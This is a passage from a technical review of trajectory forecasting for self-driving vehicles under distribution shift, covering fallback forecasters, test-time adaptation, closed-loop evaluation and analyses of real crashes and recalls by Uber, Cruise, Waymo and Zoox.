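These tests created unfamiliar traffic through adversarial attacks that altered the observed tracks from a chosen moment. This gives an exact starting time for measuring delay, but the results may not carry over to a new city. The monitoring takes 5.1 ms per step, compared with 38.7 ms for an ensemble of forecasters.

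### An alarm doesn't name the cause

A lasting rise in error can come from a faulty tracker, an outdated map, new driving habits or a junction that is hard for any forecaster. Each of these needs a different response, but CUSUM can produce the same total for all of them.

Combining the two alarms would narrow down the cause a little. If errors rise while the observed tracks look normal, changed behaviour is a plausible explanation. If the tracks look unusual but errors stay low, the scene may be new but not a problem. The vehicle should also save its inputs from before each alarm so developers can look for the cause later.

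### Switching to a simpler forecaster

A simple forecaster is less accurate than a learned one in familiar traffic, but its errors don't depend on a training set. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines MTR, a learned forecaster, with a constant-velocity rule. A second network, the router, scores both forecasts in each scene, and the vehicle uses the higher-scoring one.

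The team trains the router alongside MTR. At each stage, they compare MTR's current forecasts and the constant-velocity path with the true future, and train the router to score the better one higher. Early in training, MTR is often worse than the constant-velocity path, so the router also learns from cases where MTR fails. The table shows minADE in metres.

| Forecaster | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
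|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity (no training) | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switching by disagreement of three MTRs | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Switching by router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The router had a lower error than either of its options alone, in both directions. On Argoverse, however, most of the gain came from the constant-velocity rule, which would have cut the error to 3.27 m if used every time. The router's error is still six to seven times that of a local model. Li and colleagues point out that choosing between two forecasts can't help where both are poor.

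MTR's errors are large enough to suggest that mismatched data contributes to them, along with unfamiliar traffic. An MTR trained on Waymo had a Brier-FDE of 3.63 on Argoverse 2 after Feng and colleagues converted the data to a common format. Li and colleagues report a minFDE of 12.88 m on Argoverse. The datasets and forecast lengths differ between the two studies, but a developer should rule out format problems before adding a router.

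Disagreement between models worked less well as the signal for switching. The team trained three copies of MTR and switched to a constant-velocity forecast when the copies' forecasts differed by more than a threshold. On Waymo, this performed worse than never switching.

A fallback to constant velocity gives the planner one future instead of six, and it predicts that every car in a bend will leave the road. It also slightly reduces accuracy in ordinary traffic, because the router sometimes selects the wrong forecaster. A rule that follows the lane would avoid the problem with bends, and Li and colleagues suggest trying more elaborate rules.

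### Planning cautiously when models disagree

The vehicle can also keep its networks and change how the planner uses them. An early statement of this idea comes from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained several networks to imitate expert driving. Network $k$ gives each candidate path $y$ for the vehicle a probability density $q_k(y\mid x)$, which is high if an expert would probably drive that way in scene $x$. The cautious planner picks the path whose lowest rating is best:

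$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y\mid x).$$

A milder version uses the average rating. The planner also favours paths that lead towards the destination, which the formula leaves out. Suppose three networks rate two paths as follows:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −1 | −1 | −8 | −3.3 | −8 |
| Slow down | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 |

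Carrying on has the better average rating, although one network rates it as very unlikely for an expert. The cautious rule selects slowing down. The variance of the ratings, 10.9 for carrying on and 0.2 for slowing down, also serves as a warning.

Filos and colleagues trained driving models in one simulated town and tested them on road shapes that the town lacked. The table shows the share of journeys completed without a crash or traffic violation.

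| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using several networks helped on all three road types, but the most cautious rule wasn't always the best. More than half of the roundabout journeys still failed. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 70 trials, so small differences may be due to chance.

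In the simulator, the variance was often high four seconds before a crash, while a single network's rating gave no useful warning. But *Forecasting the Past* reports an AUC of only 51 to 52% on *Shifts* for alarms based on this kind of ensemble. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, in which case they still agree closely. The ratings also measure resemblance to expert driving, so a low rating doesn't mean a path leads to a collision.

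An extended version hands control to a human driver when disagreement exceeds a limit, then trains on what the driver does. Its success rate on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. A vehicle without a human driver would need another safe response, such as slowing down or stopping.

### Learning from what just happened

Unlike most other systems, a forecaster can get correct answers to train on without human labelling. Six seconds after making a six-second forecast, a vehicle has recorded where everyone went. *T4P* (2024), by Park, Jeong and colleagues, uses these recordings to keep training the forecaster while the vehicle drives, an approach called test-time training.

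At time $t$, the software takes the scene from $t-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the length of the forecast. It adjusts the network to reduce

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{forecast}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

then makes a new forecast from the present scene. The first term is the error of the closest mode. For the second, the software hides random parts of the tracks and lane lines, and the network has to fill them in from the rest. The network also trains on this task before the vehicle sets off.

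Earlier methods of this kind updated only the last layer, because training a whole network on a few new examples can damage what it learned before. The reconstruction task reduces this damage. Filling in a hidden piece of track requires information about the lane and the neighbours, so the deeper layers get useful training even from a single scene. The next table shows minADE in metres for a forecaster trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft. The input layers turn tracks and lanes into lists of numbers.

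| Updated parts | Forecast error only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| Decoder and encoder | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Decoder, encoder and input layers | 0.942 | 0.776 |

With the forecast error alone, updating the whole network was worse than updating just the decoder. With reconstruction, each additional part improved the result.

*T4P* also stores each road user's habits in a token, a short list of numbers that the network adds to its description of that road user's track. A new car starts with the standard token for vehicles, and training adjusts it to fit the driver. When the recording ends, the software averages the tokens for each type of road user and uses the averages as starting points in the next recording.

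The team tested six transfers between datasets. In the table, MEK is an earlier method that updates only the last layer. All values are minADE in metres.

| Trained on → tested on | Forecast | No adaptation | MEK | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.047 | 0.892 | 0.537 |
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 1.391 | 0.746 | 0.391 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.336 |
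| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.122 | 1.006 | 0.776 |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.153 | 1.117 | 0.996 |

*T4P* reduced the error in every case, by 12% to 72%. The two forecasters trained on INTERACTION improved the most. The comparison doesn't include a forecaster trained on the test dataset, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error better preparation could remove. A forecaster trained on that dataset that also adapts while driving would be an even better reference, since learning the habits of the driver ahead may help in familiar cities too.

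Adaptation without labels, which is common in image recognition, did badly. A method that only updates the network's normalisation statistics raised the average error from 0.956 to 1.050 m in the three-second tests and from 0.965 to 1.142 m in the six-second ones. The team says this happened because one scene contains many road users who move in different ways, so a single correction doesn't fit them all.

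Each update has to finish in time for the next forecast. When it updated at every step, *T4P* processed ten scenes a second with an error of 0.39 m. Updating at every twentieth step raised the speed to 24.2 scenes a second, but also raised the error to 0.81 m. MEK processed only 3.3 scenes a second, with an error of 0.75 m. These tests used a workstation graphics card that was running nothing else, whereas a vehicle's processor may also have to run perception and planning.

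### Labels arrive late

A road user has to stay in view for the whole history and forecast before the first label is complete. With two seconds of history and a six-second forecast, that takes eight seconds. Two cars approaching each other, each at 10 m/s, cover a combined 160 m in that time and have often passed each other by then. The memory of habits should therefore help most with a car that the vehicle follows for a while, and least with a road user who has just appeared at a junction.

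The team's own test supports this. In the move from INTERACTION to Lyft, individual tokens reduced the error from 0.581 to 0.391 m when recordings lasted about 20 seconds. When the team cut the recordings to about three seconds, the same length as the forecast, the tokens made almost no difference (0.752 against 0.751 m).

A forecaster can adapt sooner by waiting for only part of the forecast period, but this has limits. One version of MEK waited for only half of it. In the INTERACTION to Lyft test, that version's minADE was 1.283 m, compared with 0.746 m for the version that waited for the full period. The half-period version's final error was exactly the same as before adaptation in all six tests, presumably because labels for the first half gave the last layer no information about the second half.

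If a test ignores the delay in labels and updates the model on movements that wouldn't yet have happened on the road, the model will also look better than it is. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of adaptation methods for general time series, makes the delay an explicit setting and enforces it in its code. Tests of trajectory forecasters could do the same and report results for several delays.

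The accuracy of the labels also depends on the tracker. If a fault makes every car appear to drift sideways, the recorded futures will include that drift, and adaptation will train the forecaster to predict it. The alarm that triggers the learning doesn't show whether the sensors and tracker are working, so a vehicle should check them before it starts learning from an unfamiliar scene.

### Keeping what the forecaster already knew

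A network that adapts to one place can lose accuracy in another, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive planner is prone to it. Feng and colleagues measured a similar loss when they trained AutoBot on one dataset after another. *T4P* reports its main results only on the new dataset, so they don't show how well the adapted forecaster would do back in familiar traffic.

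Predictions of rare manoeuvres are especially likely to get worse when a forecaster trains continuously during a drive. In an hour on a motorway, nearly all the new labels show cars keeping their speed and lane. A forecaster that trains on them may become slightly more accurate every minute while it gets worse at predicting a child running into the road, and the average error during the drive wouldn't reveal the decline.

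One way to limit forgetting is to change very little of the network. The modular adapters of Kothari and colleagues do this with a small number of added weights. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes a method by Moon and Seo for robots that work with people. During operation, the method keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts only a short list of numbers for each person. Training repeats such adjustments to prepare the shared network for them. Other methods in the survey keep a memory of recent examples and add to it once the true future is known. In one study of motion in videos, discarding the oldest entries first was good enough.

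In recent work on time series, TAFAS (2025) trains small correction modules on complete or partial labels, and COSA (2026) reduces the adaptation to a single module at the model's output, according to *Training on the Future*. The audit also relates its own approach to recursive least squares with exponential forgetting, an old method that updates a linear correction and gives older data less weight. If each label counts for 2% less with every step, one from 100 steps ago has 13% of its original weight. Such a correction is designed to discount old data, but updating it changes only its own few parameters, so switching it off restores the original forecaster exactly.

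These methods haven't been shown to work on traffic with maps and several possible futures. A linear correction could fix forecasts that are always 5% too short, but not errors that arise because the network hasn't learned how traffic moves through a roundabout. Some newer work on driving adapts end-to-end systems, which plan a path from sensor data. One example is *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), which also cites earlier methods for adapting a model without losing what it has already learned.

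### Testing a forecaster that changes while driving

A safety test normally applies to one fixed set of weights. A forecaster that updates its weights ten times a second goes through 36,000 versions in an hour, and nobody can test them all in advance. Two vehicles that leave the depot with the same weights return with different ones. After a crash, investigators would need the exact weights in use at the time, or a complete record of the updates that led to them.

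Running the original forecaster alongside the adapted one would provide some protection. After observing each actual trajectory, the software can compare the two forecasters' errors and return to the original if the adapted one does worse. This requires a second forecast at every step. It also can't detect whether the adapted forecaster has forgotten how to predict emergencies, because a drive without emergencies provides none to test it on.

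For those, the vehicle could carry a fixed set of recorded dangerous scenes and test each new version on it before use. With 1,000 scenes at 10 ms each, a test takes ten seconds, which is far too long to repeat after every update. The vehicle would instead have to collect labels for several minutes, train a copy and switch to it only if it passes the test. It would then lose the quick adaptation to individual drivers that cut the remaining error by a third in *T4P*'s longest recordings.

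A slower option is to keep the weights fixed while driving and send the recordings to the developer, who retrains one forecaster for the whole fleet and tests it before releasing the update. The brief fine-tuning on roundabouts in *STEP* suggests that a little retraining can recover most of the lost accuracy. Until the update arrives, the vehicle has to rely on an alarm and a cautious planner.

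## Do better forecasts make the vehicle drive more safely?

A more accurate forecaster doesn't always make a vehicle drive more safely. In simulations where a planner acts on the forecasts, vehicles with small forecasting networks have driven about as well as those with larger, more accurate ones, and changing the planner has prevented more collisions than changing the forecaster. Most published scores come from open-loop tests, which use recorded traffic that the vehicle can't influence. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle drives using the forecasts, so researchers can measure whether lower forecast error improves its driving.

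### Errors that change the plan

Suppose a vehicle needs 4 seconds to turn across an oncoming lane. If the next car will arrive in 8 seconds and the forecaster predicts 6, the forecast is off by 2 seconds but the vehicle turns safely anyway. If the car will arrive in 3.8 seconds and the forecaster predicts 4.2, the error is only 0.4 seconds, but the vehicle turns into its path. One can measure this difference by the extra cost that a wrong forecast causes:

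$$\text{planning loss}=J\big(u(\hat y),y\big)-J\big(u(y),y\big).$$

$u(\hat y)$ is the plan based on the forecast, and $u(y)$ is the plan based on the true future. $J$ is the total penalty for a plan in the traffic that actually follows, including delays and collisions. The planning loss is zero in the first case and very large in the second.

Even this measure assumes that other people do the same thing whatever the vehicle does. Suppose one forecaster predicts that a merging driver will wait, so the vehicle carries on and the driver waits. Another predicts that the driver will merge, so the vehicle brakes and the driver merges. Both forecasts come true on the road, but only one can match a recording. The vehicle's reactions can also create situations that human drivers rarely cause, such as stopping halfway through a merge, so the forecaster has little training data for them.

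### Eight forecasters in simulated traffic

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasters in SUMMIT, a simulator in which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians react to one another. The forecasters ranged from a constant-velocity model to the neural networks HiVT and LaneGCN. The training data came from the same simulator, so the tests didn't introduce new sensors or a new recording format.

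For each forecaster, the vehicle drove 50 short routes with each of two planners. RVO is a simple planner that avoids the predicted paths over a short time window. DESPOT searches through possible futures and allows for uncertainty and other people's reactions. The driving score is the average of safety, speed and smoothness.

The team measured each forecaster's error on recordings and again while the vehicle was driving. They report how far each change in the measurement moved the correlation between error and driving score. If the total they give is the distance to a perfect correlation of −1, the correlations themselves are:

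| Error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, single path | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Recorded traffic, best of several paths | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Error while driving, single path | −0.77 | −0.51 |

A useful error measure should have a strong negative correlation with driving performance, because lower errors should go with better driving. When measured on recordings, the single-path error had no relation to driving performance with the RVO planner, and with the DESPOT planner the vehicle tended to drive better with less accurate forecasters. When measured during driving, the error had the expected negative correlation for both planners. But with only eight forecasters, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.71 to be statistically significant, and only the −0.77 correlation is.

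Tran and colleagues conclude that the difference between recorded and interactive traffic explains 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. These figures aren't shares of a whole, because by the same calculation, counting the best of several paths explains another 70% with RVO, for a total of 147%. The routes were also drawn at random for each forecaster. A forecaster that happened to get harder routes would have both a higher error and a worse driving score, which could strengthen the correlation.

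Counting only the road users who might affect the plan also moved the correlation in the right direction, but by just 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT. Safety makes up only a third of the driving score, and the safety measure counts any approach within 1 m as a collision because real collisions were rare with DESPOT.

#### Forecasts that arrive late

RVO needs one forecast per step, while DESPOT uses forecasts throughout its search, so a slow forecaster leaves DESPOT less time to plan. The team therefore ran DESPOT in real time and with 10 and 30 times as much planning time. The last three columns show the driving score.

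| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Social nearest neighbour | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the planner has about 33 ms per step, enough for about 33 constant-velocity forecasts but only one from HiVT. HiVT scored 0.137 below constant velocity in real time but only 0.008 below with the longest planning time, so nearly all of the gap came from HiVT's slowness. Even with the extra time, no learned forecaster beat constant acceleration. Simulated traffic may be easier to extrapolate than real traffic, and faster hardware would reduce the delay.

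### Smaller networks drove about as well

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested newer forecasters on nuPlan, a dataset they hadn't trained on. The researchers trained MTR, Wayformer, AutoBot and a smaller version of each on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and *Shifts*, then used them to drive a simulated vehicle in 50 nuPlan scenes. In every scene, the vehicle and another road user were due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other.

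The experiments used two planners. MPCC plans around only the top-ranked predicted path of each road user. RBMPCC prepares separate plans for different predicted paths but keeps the first moments of all the plans identical, so the vehicle can wait to see what the other road user does. The table gives the number of scenes with a collision and the nuPlan score, which combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1.

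| Forecaster | minADE while driving | Collisions, MPCC | Score, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC | Score, RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0 m | 6 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 | 0.654 | 3 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 5 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 | 0.697 | 4 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 8 | 0.697 | 1 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 7 | 0.585 | 4 | 0.790 |
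| Simple motion rules | 1.52–2.93 m | 9 | 0.697 | 2 | 0.748 |

The MPCC planner had collisions in six scenes even when it was given the true future trajectories of everyone around the vehicle, so better forecasts alone couldn't have made it safe. Switching from MPCC to RBMPCC reduced the average number of scenes with a collision, across the six learned forecasters, from 6.7 to 2.7. With either planner, changing the forecaster made less difference than changing the planner did.

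The results suggest that a vehicle drives about as well with MTR-Mini as with MTR, which has a much larger network. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters and took 37 ms per forecast, compared with 60 ms for MTR. With MPCC, the two had the same score, but MTR-Mini had two more collisions. With RBMPCC, MTR-Mini scored 0.032 higher, but a collision sets a scene's score to zero, so different outcomes in two of the 50 scenes could account for the difference. These results are too weak to support Bouzidi and colleagues' claim that MTR-Mini consistently drove better.

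MTR's minADE rose only slightly on a new dataset, from 0.60 m on the familiar datasets to 0.64 m on nuPlan. The team thinks the rise was small because the training data was varied. In the interactive scenes, minADE rose to 0.94 m, which the team attributes to the difficulty of the selected scenes, though the vehicle's own behaviour may also have contributed.

Forecasts also have to stay consistent from one moment to the next. If the top-ranked path for a car alternates between turning and going straight, a planner that follows only that path will keep changing its plan. The team compared successive forecasts for the same future moment and found that AutoBot's differed about twice as much as MTR's. AutoBot and its smaller version also had the lowest scores with MPCC. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak relation between consistency and driving, but their planners worked differently, and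 the newer result depends heavily on the two AutoBot models.

The other road users in these nuPlan tests follow their recorded paths and can't react to the vehicle being tested. The simulation therefore leaves out the interaction that Tran and colleagues consider most important, and it may count collisions that a real driver would have avoided by braking.

### Where open-loop scores are still useful

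Baniodeh and colleagues found a closer link between the two kinds of test. They turned their series of Waymo forecasters into driving policies, which choose the vehicle's own motion along a given route. These policies had fewer failures in simulation as training compute grew. They point out that studies that found no such link compared different kinds of model, whereas their own models differed mainly in scale. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a study of end-to-end planners, also notes that the link does not hold across architectures.

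A developer can therefore use open-loop error with some confidence to choose between versions of one design, but needs closed-loop tests to choose between designs. Those tests are expensive and their results vary a lot. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, the closed-loop scores of two end-to-end planners were too close to show which was better. The test did reveal a trade-off between safety and progress that recorded traffic can't show, since a vehicle that stops early in a work zone will avoid most collisions but won't get through.

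### Tempe: a forecast that kept starting again

Accident investigations and recall filings show how forecasting errors have led to collisions on real roads. The most detailed account comes from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk.

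The vehicle's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its class, such as vehicle or bicycle. Each class had typical goals, so the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. When an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. It treated an object of unknown class as stationary.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
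|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

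The sensors detected her early enough, but the forecast didn't put her fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had done so 2.5 seconds before impact, the vehicle could have stopped in time by braking at less than 6 m/s², within the system's limit of 7 m/s².

The perception module misclassified the pedestrian, and the rule that discarded her tracking history turned that error into a wrong forecast. Even with the correct class, the software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it didn't assign that goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked the pedestrian steadily. The scene wasn't unusual, since Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators said they had met people crossing outside crosswalks.

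The forecast was one of several failures. The software suppressed braking for one second after it detected the emergency, and the safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on.

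### A bus, a towed pickup and a car that stopped

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a collision between a driverless car and an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus pulled out in front of the car, and its rear section hid its front section. When the bus slowed, the software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car therefore braked too late and, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*, hit the bus at about 10 mph.

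The filing's field for the cause is blank, but its description traces the problem to a software release ten weeks earlier. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", so neither unusual driving nor an unfamiliar kind of vehicle seems to explain the error. Part of the bus had become hidden from the car's sensors, and the software gave more weight to its prediction about the hidden part than to the braking the sensors detected. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the collision but did not say what it had changed in the code.

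Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions that come closer to a failure in an unfamiliar scene. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car, running the same software, made the same mistake and hit the same pickup.

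Waymo also left the cause field blank, but Waymo (2024), published on the company's website, attributed the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. It does not say what path the software predicted or whether the training data contained any such combination. The company installed new software in all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

In Las Vegas in April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a car that had begun to cross its path and then stopped. The robotaxi had slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going, according to a copy of the crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway will continue into the robotaxi's lane.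 This error could lead to a collision at speeds above 40 mph.

This case fits unexpected behaviour best, but the word "confident" also suggests a ranking error. The forecaster may have included a path in which the car stopped but given it too little probability, and minFDE doesn't measure this kind of error. A planner like RBMPCC, which prepares for several paths, might have worked better. Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles within nine days, but it is unclear from the filing whether the update changed the forecaster, the planner or both.

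A vehicle can also brake for a collision that wouldn't have happened. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Zoox vehicles that braked suddenly. Its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links this braking to four collisions, three of them with injuries. According to Zoox's recall, the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". That could mean a wrong forecast, though the summary doesn't name the faulty module.

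Other recalls have different causes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns vehicles that could stop detecting a person lying beside them and then drive off. A forecaster can't predict the movement of a person who is missing from its input. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions, and doesn't describe this as a forecasting error.

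### Who checked the repairs

The companies did most of the checking themselves. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its new software and reported that the vehicle would have predicted the woman's path and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB reports this result but doesn't describe a test of its own. An outside group, Thatcham Research in Britain, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, but it tested a standard Volvo's emergency braking, a backup system, rather than Uber's forecaster. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

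Cruise says it determined for itself that the problem wouldn't recur. In its reply, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall and asked Cruise to check that the details were correct. Waymo discussed its collisions with NHTSA on five dates, but its filing mentions no outside test of the new software. Zoox tested its update for the Las Vegas fault in simulation and in vehicles with a driver on board, then approved it through its own safety process.

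In the investigation into sudden braking, NHTSA analysed the braking events and closed the case partly because data supplied by Zoox showed that the new software had resolved the problem. The filings for the other cases don't mention outside checks, though some may have taken place.

### From single cases to rates

These cases prove that forecasting errors can contribute to real collisions, and some show the mechanism in detail, but they don't show how often such errors happen. The three recalls covered 300, 444 and 270 vehicles, which are all the vehicles that ran the affected software, not just those that made a forecasting error. Cruise and Waymo call the circumstances rare, but none of the three filings gives a rate. Each filing also followed a collision, so the filings leave out wrong forecasts that did no harm because another driver braked.

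For the same reason, a clean record after an update is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a fleet meets a pickup towed at such an angle once every five million miles on average. If it drives three million miles after the update without hitting one, the probability that it never met one is

$$e^{-3/5}\approx55\% .$$

A stronger test would simulate many versions of the original scene, with different towing angles, speeds and lane positions, and run the old and new software on each. It should also include ordinary traffic, because a change that prevents one kind of collision can cause unnecessary braking elsewhere.
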